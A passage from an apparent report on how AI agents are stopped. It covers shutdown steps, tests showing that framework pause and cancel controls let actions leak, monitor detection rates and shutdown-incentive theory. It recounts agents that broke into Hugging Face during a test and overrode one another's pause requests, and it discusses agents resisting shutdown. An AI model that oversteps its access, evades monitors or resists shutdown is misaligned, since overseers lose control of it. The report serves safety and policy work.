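5. Copy the records to a place the agents cannot reach.
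6. Settle the pending actions, starting with the nearest deadline.
7. Shut down the main program and its server.
8. Check that the stop is complete.

Blocking comes first because it prevents new harm within seconds and, unlike a power cut, leaves the program's memory intact. Revoking credentials this early is safe only if the bookkeeper has a separate bank login for cancelling payments. Open sessions have to be ended separately because, on some services, a program that has already signed in can keep working until its session expires. Automatic restarts have to be off before anyone shuts down the main program, or it may start again immediately.

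Deadlines can change the order of the steps. If the second payment were due at 10:02 instead of noon, the bookkeeper should cancel it right after the first step. If the agent may have gained control of the gate, the firm should have the cloud company cut the server's network connection, or cut its power if that fails. For an agent that runs machinery, the first step must not shut down whatever keeps the machine in a safe state.

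This sequence may need help from a bank, an email provider and two cloud companies, all of which may be slow to act. A similar problem arose when the Conficker worm spread across the internet from November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition to contain it, but one participant, whom Perez quotes, said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez proposes that, before an agent starts work, everyone needed to stop it should be bound by a plan. A small firm is unlikely to get its bank to sign one, but it can find out in advance whom to call and how quickly the bank can cancel a payment.

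### What to keep and how to check

The records should let someone work out later what the agent did, why, and what it left unfinished. For the bill-paying agent, they should include the model version, the model's input and output text, the agent's stored memory, its schedules, the credentials it used and a list of its helpers. They should also include every order the agent sent, with its time and unique number, and the stop order, with the name of whoever gave it.

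Copying logs and other evidence should begin long before any stop or cleanup, since an agent that can edit its own log may already have done so. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt Artifactory, it wiped a message board it did not know existed. Some record survived, as OpenAI could later quote messages from May, but the team had removed live evidence of the problem it was trying to fix. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible, which took it out of use without destroying it.

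An agent that has gone quiet may only be waiting for its next scheduled round. The firm can treat the stop as complete when all of these are true:

- Every credential that the agent or its helper held fails when someone tries it.
- Every program they started has ended, and a test invoice sets nothing off.
- Every pending action has gone through, failed or been cancelled, or a named person is following it up.
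- The bank's and the email provider's own records show no new activity by the agents, over a period longer than any retry interval or schedule.

The outside records are the best evidence because the agents can't alter them. Suppose the bank reports at 10:06 that the 4,000 dollars left the account just after ten. The stop can still be complete, but the bookkeeper now has to ask for the money back and make sure nobody restarts the program in a state where it would send the order again.

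### Pauses that let actions through

Many operators build agents with a framework, a ready-made kit that includes controls for pausing, cancelling and limiting the time of a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether these controls do what their names suggest. While a run waits for approval, no action the operator wants to control should happen. A rejected action should never happen, and resuming a run should not repeat an action. Once the framework reports a cancellation or a time-out, nothing further should take effect.

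Framework makers don't formally promise all this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, practical guides and documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that users can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". An operator who reads that would probably expect the whole run to wait.

Khan wrote a very small program for each control in each framework, with no AI model involved, and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. A log recorded exactly when each action took effect. Every framework failed at least one test.

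| Framework | Do other actions go ahead during an approval pause? | Does resuming repeat an action? | Can an action land after cancellation? | Can an action land after a reported time-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
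| CrewAI | It has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the time-out only after the action has landed |

The failure during pauses comes from running actions in parallel to save time. Suppose a customer-service agent closes an account and issues a refund in the same step, and the operator has attached an approval request to the closure. The pause holds the closure, but the refund goes out while the manager is still reading the request, and rejecting the request can't recall the refund. A faster manager would not help, because in the failures Khan traced, the action finished before the framework could accept any decision. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

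Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that were in the same step as the approval request, but on a parallel branch, ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval request on its own branch. An operator can therefore avoid much of the danger by putting an approval request directly before each risky action, instead of relying on one request to pause the whole workflow.

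LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted step from the start, so an email sent just before the approval request goes out twice, as its documentation mentions. Cancellation fails when a tool runs on a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt. The framework reports that the run has ended, but the tool keeps running until it finishes its work. The OpenAI kit avoids one version of this problem by not allowing its own time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for programmers but better than a time limit that doesn't work.

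Khan tested whether real models would trigger the leak by running four of them on three tasks that had caused it in an earlier experiment. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the risky action took effect during the pause. The rate ranged from none of 300 runs with DeepSeek to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. The leak occurred every time a model requested the risky action together with another action.

Those rates are weak evidence of what happens in everyday use, because the models are now old and the test program put the risky action beside the approval request, where it was already known to leak from tests with random workflows. In customer-service conversations from an existing test suite, models requested risky actions in 71 batches and never combined one with a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o requested two or more risky actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. But when Khan wrote tasks that needed two risky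 steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. The leak is therefore rare in some kinds of work and nearly certain in others, and an operator may not know which kind an agent will do next.

Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from users and programmers. None described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Such cases may be rare, or people who reject an action may not check whether something else went ahead.

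### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that holds any action needing approval until a decision arrives, and permanently blocks the action if it is rejected. It identifies each action by its run and a unique key, so it can block repeats. After a run is cancelled, it blocks everything else from that run, including late requests from tools that are still working. The framework may still run steps in the wrong order, but the gate keeps those actions from reaching the outside world.

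With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. The gate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in all six frameworks. In 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a thousandth of a second to each. Those changes were approved automatically, so the test did not measure how long people would take to decide.

A tool bypasses the gate if a programmer forgets to connect it, so Khan also had the operating system block the tools' access to every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then produces an error that someone is likely to notice, instead of quietly sending money. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need separate restrictions. The gate can't recall a payment it has released. If the gate breaks down, all the actions that depend on it stop. Stopping is sensible for supplier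 payments but could be dangerous for an agent that adjusts medical equipment.

Even a small gate is easy to get wrong. Tests and formal checks exposed two errors in earlier versions of SoundGate, one of which could release the same action twice. Engines that let long tasks survive crashes may not pause every action either. When Khan tested one such engine, Temporal, it did not repeat the finished action when it resumed, but a parallel action still went ahead while it waited for approval.

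### Why a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation

A graceful stop often includes asking the agent to finish its current task and list any remaining work. In tests, some models have interfered with shutdown, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this from systems that pursue goals effectively.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the incentives in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. For example, suppose an agent is considering a purchase that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 dollars to the firm and a 20% chance of costing it 20 dollars. The manager knows which is the case. The average results are:

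- Buy now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 dollars.
- Switch off: 0 dollars.
- Let the manager decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 dollars.

Letting the manager decide is best because it delays the decision until someone has better information, as with the data archive. An agent with these beliefs and this goal has no reason to disable its off-switch.

However, the result depends on the agent's uncertainty and the manager's judgement. If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, letting the manager decide is worth 8 − 12*e* dollars, which is better than buying now if *e* is below one third. If the agent is 99% sure that the purchase is good, buying now is worth 9.70 dollars and letting the manager decide is worth 9.90 − 10.10*e*, so the agent does better by ignoring the off-switch if the manager is wrong more than about 2% of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting,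 which is a serious weakness because a malfunctioning agent may well be certain and wrong.

The game also assumes that the agent's goal is to serve the person. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents with other goals. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. To say that an agent "prefers" an outcome means only that it behaves as if it did. Thornley proves three theorems, which hold under stated conditions:

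- An agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing.
- An agent that discriminates among outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the cost it will accept.

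Giving weight to distant outcomes makes an agent good at long projects, but it can also lead the agent to avoid shutdown. An agent with a year-long project might accept a week's delay to avoid a shutdown next month, whereas an agent that optimizes only for the next minute would not. Designers therefore can't assume that the shutdown button will keep working when they make an agent better at planning.

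The theorems don't prove that any particular agent will resist shutdown, since the agent may not meet their conditions. They can guide designers, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help keep the agent under control.

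The operator can still ask an agent for a list of unfinished work, which may save hours. But someone should check the list against the bank's records, and the gate and the grace-period timer should work whatever the agent does. Perez similarly argues that an agent should not be able to decide whether a valid stop order applies to it or disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

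An outside mechanism still needs a person or another system to trigger it. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of the signs were plain. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

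OpenAI now has an AI system monitor such text and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe warnings, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped*. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI told two members of Congress in a letter on September 2, 2026 that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, The Next Web (2026) reported.

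The 30-minute rule has the right default, since staff who remain unsure have to pause the activity. But half an hour is a long time for a fast agent. At 200 payments an hour, the bill-paying agent could make 100 more payments in that time, and the firm would be losing its chance to cancel the earliest ones. A timer could pause the agent after two minutes unless someone dismissed the alarm, which would also cover cases where nobody answers.

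An automatic shutdown works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never detected, and only eight were detected in all ten trials. The attacks were specially designed, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to detect, but a company could not rely on such a monitor alone.

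Other developers focus on carrying out the stop. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It does this by blocking the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for actions that need those credentials, but blocking them would not stop a payment that the bank has already accepted.

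The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence. Under some versions, the chips would stop unless someone kept renewing the licence. An agent could not avoid shutdown by blocking a stop order, because none would be needed. But a fault in the licensing service could halt thousands of harmless systems. Perez notes that the scheme's value also depends on who decides about renewals and what evidence they have.

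False alarms are a problem for any automatic trigger because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, of which one is dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous tasks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. On average, the company gets about 50 false alarms and 0.9 genuine ones a day. Stopping automatically at every alarm is worthwhile only if a genuine stop prevents, on average, at least 56 times as much harm as a false one causes. If a false alarm pauses one task and costs 20 dollars, a genuine stop has to prevent about 1,100 dollars of harm, which is plausible. If a false alarm shuts down a whole service and costs 2,000 dollars, a genuine stop has to prevent about 111,000 dollars of harm.

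The company should therefore match the severity of its response to the strength of the evidence. It could automatically pause a single task after any alarm but require stronger evidence before shutting down the service. OpenAI has described a system of graded responses.

A second monitor might provide stronger evidence. If two equally good monitors made mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 50 a day to one every four days and still catch 81% of dangerous tasks. In practice, two monitors that read the same text will often make the same mistake, so the second should look at something else, such as network traffic. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the independence of security controls among the incident's lessons.

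### Forged and unauthorised orders

Automatic triggers also let outsiders stop a service by making a harmless agent look dangerous. A more direct method is to forge a stop order. The stranger who got an agent to shut itself down and delete its files only had to change a display name. Perez concludes that a system must verify both who sent an order and whether that person is authorized to order that particular stop. The agent should not do this check itself, because it may be faulty or easy to fool.

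Khan shows how a gate can check decisions using a code computed from a secret key, the run, the action and the decision itself. Changing "reject" to "approve" without the key makes the code invalid, and in Khan's tests the gate refused both forged approvals and forged rejections. A stop order should also include the time and a unique number, or an attacker could record a genuine order and resend it later. These measures don't help if someone steals the key or pressures its holder.

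A false order to resume is often more dangerous than a false order to stop. During the July incident, one agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems looked unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. The board had no way to verify that anyone was entitled to give that order. Requests to stop carried no more weight, and one agent posted that others had ignored "our pause requests". Messages cannot replace a gate because agents can choose whether to follow them.

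Pausing should therefore require lighter checks than resuming. The firm could let any signed-in employee pause the bill-paying agent but only the bookkeeper resume it, much as anyone can stop an escalator but only someone with the key can restart it. A shutdown that would cut off thousands of users should require a stricter check, and an immediate pause can limit the harm while that check is done.

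Strict checks can also cause a missed stop. The person with the key may be asleep, or the sign-in service may be down, perhaps because the agent has overloaded it. The system for ordering a stop should therefore not share servers or accounts with the agent. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. For example, a child alone with an overheating oven could then turn it off.

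## Who may order a stop, and how often one happens

A gate can check whether someone is authorised to order a stop only if somebody has already decided who is. The law can do three separate things here, as the example of an escalator shows. It can require the manufacturer to fit a stop button, require a transit employee who sees a trapped rider to press it, and empower an inspector to close the escalator over its owner's objections. For AI systems, the equivalents are a capacity to stop, a private duty to stop and a public power to order a stop. A law that creates one of these may not create the others, so a system may have a stop button that nobody has to press, or an official may have the power to order a shutdown that no engineer can carry out.

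### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act contains all three but gives them to different parties. The capacity comes from Article 14(4)(e), the source of the "stop button" phrase. It requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that human overseers can interrupt them. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and policing, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The agent that pays a small firm's bills would probably not count. Perez notes that even where the article applies, it gives no public authority any power over the button.

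The duty to stop falls mainly on the operator, which the Act calls the deployer. Under Article 26(5), an operator must suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. The developer writes the instructions, and the operator usually can't inspect the model, so the operator may have little basis for that judgement. Developers have a similar duty under Article 20 to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have reason to think breaks the Act. Under both articles, the company that would lose money from a stop decides whether the duty applies.

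National regulators and the European Commission hold the public powers. Under Articles 79 to 83, the national regulators that police unsafe products can require a company to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system by a deadline of at most 15 working days, and can act themselves if the company does not. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing technical documents. For general-purpose models, such as the one inside the billing agent, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

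These are powers over products on a market, and they can be slow. They also apply to running systems, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system. But an agent making 200 payments an hour, day and night, would make about 100,000 in 15 working days. The regulator could set a shorter deadline, but only after evaluating the system.

Much of this does not apply yet. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postpones the high-risk obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 14, 20 and 26, so developers do not yet have to build the stop button and operators do not yet have to suspend anything.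 The obligations will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and from 2028 to other high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

The regulators' powers are in a later chapter. Perez says Articles 82 and 83, under which a regulator could recall a high-risk system, apply from August 2, 2026. Regulators probably can't use them much until the postponed sections take effect more than a year later, because those sections define which systems are high-risk as well as requiring them to be stoppable. Article 93 does not depend on that definition, so it may be the EU's most usable power to order a stop for now. But it covers only the model, so the rest of an agent could keep running.

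When several companies share a system, the Act mostly tells them whom to notify. An operator that suspends use must inform the developer and the regulator. A developer that learns of a serious incident has up to 15 days to report it, or 10 if someone has died. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A software firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system generally takes over the developer's duties, including the duty to act, even though the original developer may still run the model and be the only one able to switch it off.

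### Korea and Vietnam

Korea gives its government agencies a more direct power to order a stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can tell a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. This trigger suits an emergency because it depends on danger, and the agency does not have to show that anyone has broken a rule. However, the law lets the science minister recommend but not require that systems have a shutdown function. An agency could therefore order a shutdown that the developer never built the system to perform, and the developer might argue that this was good cause to refuse. Because so many agencies can give the order, each may also assume that another will.

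Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fix these problems. It lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to do it.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and to notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any of the national laws.

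Article 12 still has two gaps. It does not require anyone to build systems that can be suspended quickly, and it applies only after a serious incident. Article 35, a transitional rule, allows earlier action, but it applies only to systems that were already running when the law took effect. These have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the authorities can have one suspended if they find that it poses a risk of serious harm. Vietnam's authorities can therefore suspend old systems on broader grounds than new ones, which seems the wrong way round for a technology that is becoming more capable.

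### What forty instruments leave out

Perez compared forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, two Chinese regulations and California's AI Transparency Act.

Only the AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law are aimed at systems in operation. The Chinese regulations, written mainly to control information, let regulators suspend a service. California's law is about labelling output as AI-generated. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer do this, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system, but others can continue to use it.

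The US government has no AI-specific power to halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary early access to new models but did not authorise compulsory licensing, and officials used export controls to act against two Anthropic models that month. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority power over the model or specifies what it should do with the report. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

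Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each committed to delay or withhold dangerous models under certain conditions, but their policies do not provide for halting a model that is already in use. Even a pause in development can be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its policy. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued to develop it.

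The seven binding instruments also omit most of what people would need to know to carry out a stop. None specifies the order of steps, so no rule would require a regulator dealing with the billing agent to have payments blocked before anyone switches off the server. None provides for a halt at several stop sites at once. Only China's 2026 regulation on humanlike chatbots has even a partial rule on what to preserve. It requires a company that limits or stops its service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records.

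None of the seven sets conditions for restarting either. Aviation regulators routinely set such conditions. The US ban on the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date, and the Federal Aviation Administration lifted it in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections that every aircraft needed "before further flight". It had handled Boeing's 787 similarly in 2013, after two battery incidents. Airlines could resume flights before the accident investigations finished, but only after making the required repairs. An AI developer under a shutdown order would not know what it had to fix or who would check the fix.

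The survey understates how much law covers some autonomous systems, because Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Texas law requires the state to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle that is not in safe condition. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the October 2023 crash, and it could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 without any new AI law.

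Regulators can also use general consumer law to order a model deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. But the Commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, and models are easy to copy. Gaps in the law are probably widest for AI agents that do office work, since they usually need no permit that an official could suspend.

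### Proposals in the United States

Four American proposals, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to be able to stop their models. They differ mainly in who else could order a stop.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), US House | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
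| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The developer | Fast-track attempt blocked in September 2026, not law |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | The developer, or state officials facing an imminent threat | Not binding, and in need of legislation |

SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown covered the training of a model, the model itself and every modified version that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies outside the developer's control, which could be most of the copies of a model that anyone can download. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability in some circumstances.

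The bill would also have made developers state in advance when they would shut a model down, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez credits it as the first proposal to address the downsides of stopping a model. The infrastructure clause is sensible, but developers could abuse it, because they would have a better excuse for leaving a model on as more power grids and hospitals came to rely on it.

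The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year. The firm with the billing agent is far too small to be covered, but the developer of the agent's model might well qualify. That developer would have to be able to do four things:

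- Stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce output.
- End users' access to the system.
- Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.
- Shut the system down.

Suspending an account is the most useful of these against one faulty agent, because it doesn't affect other customers. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Like SB 1047, the bill addresses the risk to critical infrastructure, but here the Secretary has to weigh that risk when writing the rules.

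The Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Loss of control requires no minimum harm and includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so it could cover quite small malfunctions. Preventing wrongful stops would then depend mostly on the requirement that the Secretary's action be proportionate.

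The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they escaped, since the bill describes red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be better for the bill's text to settle this before an emergency.

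A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check by audit, inspection or similar means, and the company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for a violation. No other American proposal that Perez examined requires companies to preserve the weights and telemetry. However, the bill does not specify whether the company must save them before the halt, when some records may exist only in temporary memory. It also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. An order would bind only the company that operates the AI system, so the Secretary could not use it to make an unrelated cloud company switch off an agent's server.

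One supporter in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu) argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. That is plausible for some customers, but if it were true in general, developers would add these controls without a law.

The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the companies would decide when to use it, according to the bill's sponsor, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request. Paul asked whether doctors would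 have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

Paul's question is fair if the duty has no clear limits, and the House bill's thresholds are one answer. A more basic weakness of Kennedy's bill is that it would let a developer refuse to stop. The objection did not defeat the bill, but its prospects were already poor. Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators did not expect any of the three AI bills under discussion to advance.

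### California's second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom returned to the central idea of SB 1047 two years after vetoing it, signing Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026. The order gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains, but it did not impose a kill switch. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that the order followed loss-of-control incidents at major developers, including the Hugging Face breach.

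The recommendations came out on the day of the deadline in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented them in Washington two days later. They would let state officials order a halt if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

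CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as meant for cases where companies refuse to contain their own systems. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The demonstration improves on SB 1047's requirement as Perez describes it, because an untested shutdown procedure may not work. Faster reporting also matters because officials need evidence before they can act.

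California's officials could act earlier than the Secretary of Homeland Security could under the House bill, because they would not have to wait for an incident. They would therefore be less likely to miss a necessary stop but more likely to order a wrongful one, so the definition of compelling evidence matters a great deal. The rule for lifting an order also needs work. Switching a model off may be enough to end the imminent danger, but the danger may return as soon as the model is switched back on. The orders that grounded aircraft avoided this problem by requiring a repair before the planes could fly again.

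None of the recommendations is binding. California's legislators return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

How much such laws would achieve depends partly on what stops harmful AI systems now. Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that involve AI. Of the 1,480 incidents in a copy from May 2026, Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately apply them to the other 1,400. Both models read the same summaries and news reports. Perez settled some of their disagreements personally and the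 rest by rules fixed in advance.

The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, such as ordinary crimes that happened to involve AI. In about 80% of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a private company or institution | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
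| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Built-in cutoffs, which most closely resemble the kill switch lawmakers have in mind, triggered only 32 of the 241 stops. More often, someone decided to end the system's use. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

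The database collects things that went wrong, and a cutoff that prevents an accident is unlikely to make the news. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that a dangerous AI system has an 80% chance of continuing to run. The database probably also makes built-in cutoffs look rarer than they are, because they are the stops most likely to work before anyone notices a problem.

The 80% figure also depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. It does count Uber's suspension of driverless testing in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases look much alike, and counting every prompt withdrawal as a stop would give a figure below 80%.

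### What was missing

The study found that a stop had been possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In 506, a stop was technically possible but nobody had the legal authority to require it. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first.

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of a typical legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. A fatal crash in 2016 is an example of a typical technical gap. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky, and nothing in the car could recognise the danger in time to brake.

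The missing element varied with the kind of harm. It was authority in 128 of 139 cases of economic harm, 129 of 143 cases of societal harm and 236 of 286 cases of harm from information, such as deepfakes. In cases of physical harm, technology was missing in 51 and authority in only 13. Chatbots and other conversational systems account for 18 of the 51, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

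The pattern also changes with the system's autonomy. The study uses "agentic" to mean roughly the same as "autonomous". Perez reports stop rates and missing elements for each level of autonomy, and subtraction gives the number of unused stops.

| Kind of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 | 883 |
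| Assists a human decision | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 | 210 |
| Agentic | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 | 120 |

When an agentic system lacked something needed for a stop, it was nearly always the technology. This supports laws that require a capacity to stop. But in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents where no stop occurred, a stop was already available and nobody used it. A law that only required developers to build a switch would not have helped in those cases, just as the working button at Davis station did not. Such cases need a duty to act or a stop that works automatically.

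The table also shows that people or institutions stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. This may be because many agentic systems are vehicles, and regulators could already suspend vehicle permits. Perez does not claim to know the reason, and warns that the two models' answers matched less often on autonomy than on what had stopped a system.

The study provides little evidence about AI agents that use tools and accounts. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents, which is too few to support any rule about software agents. Half of the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier, and the copy Perez used was made before the events of June and July 2026. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped. One was a Cruise taxi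 that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite early attempts to correct it.

### How far to trust the coding

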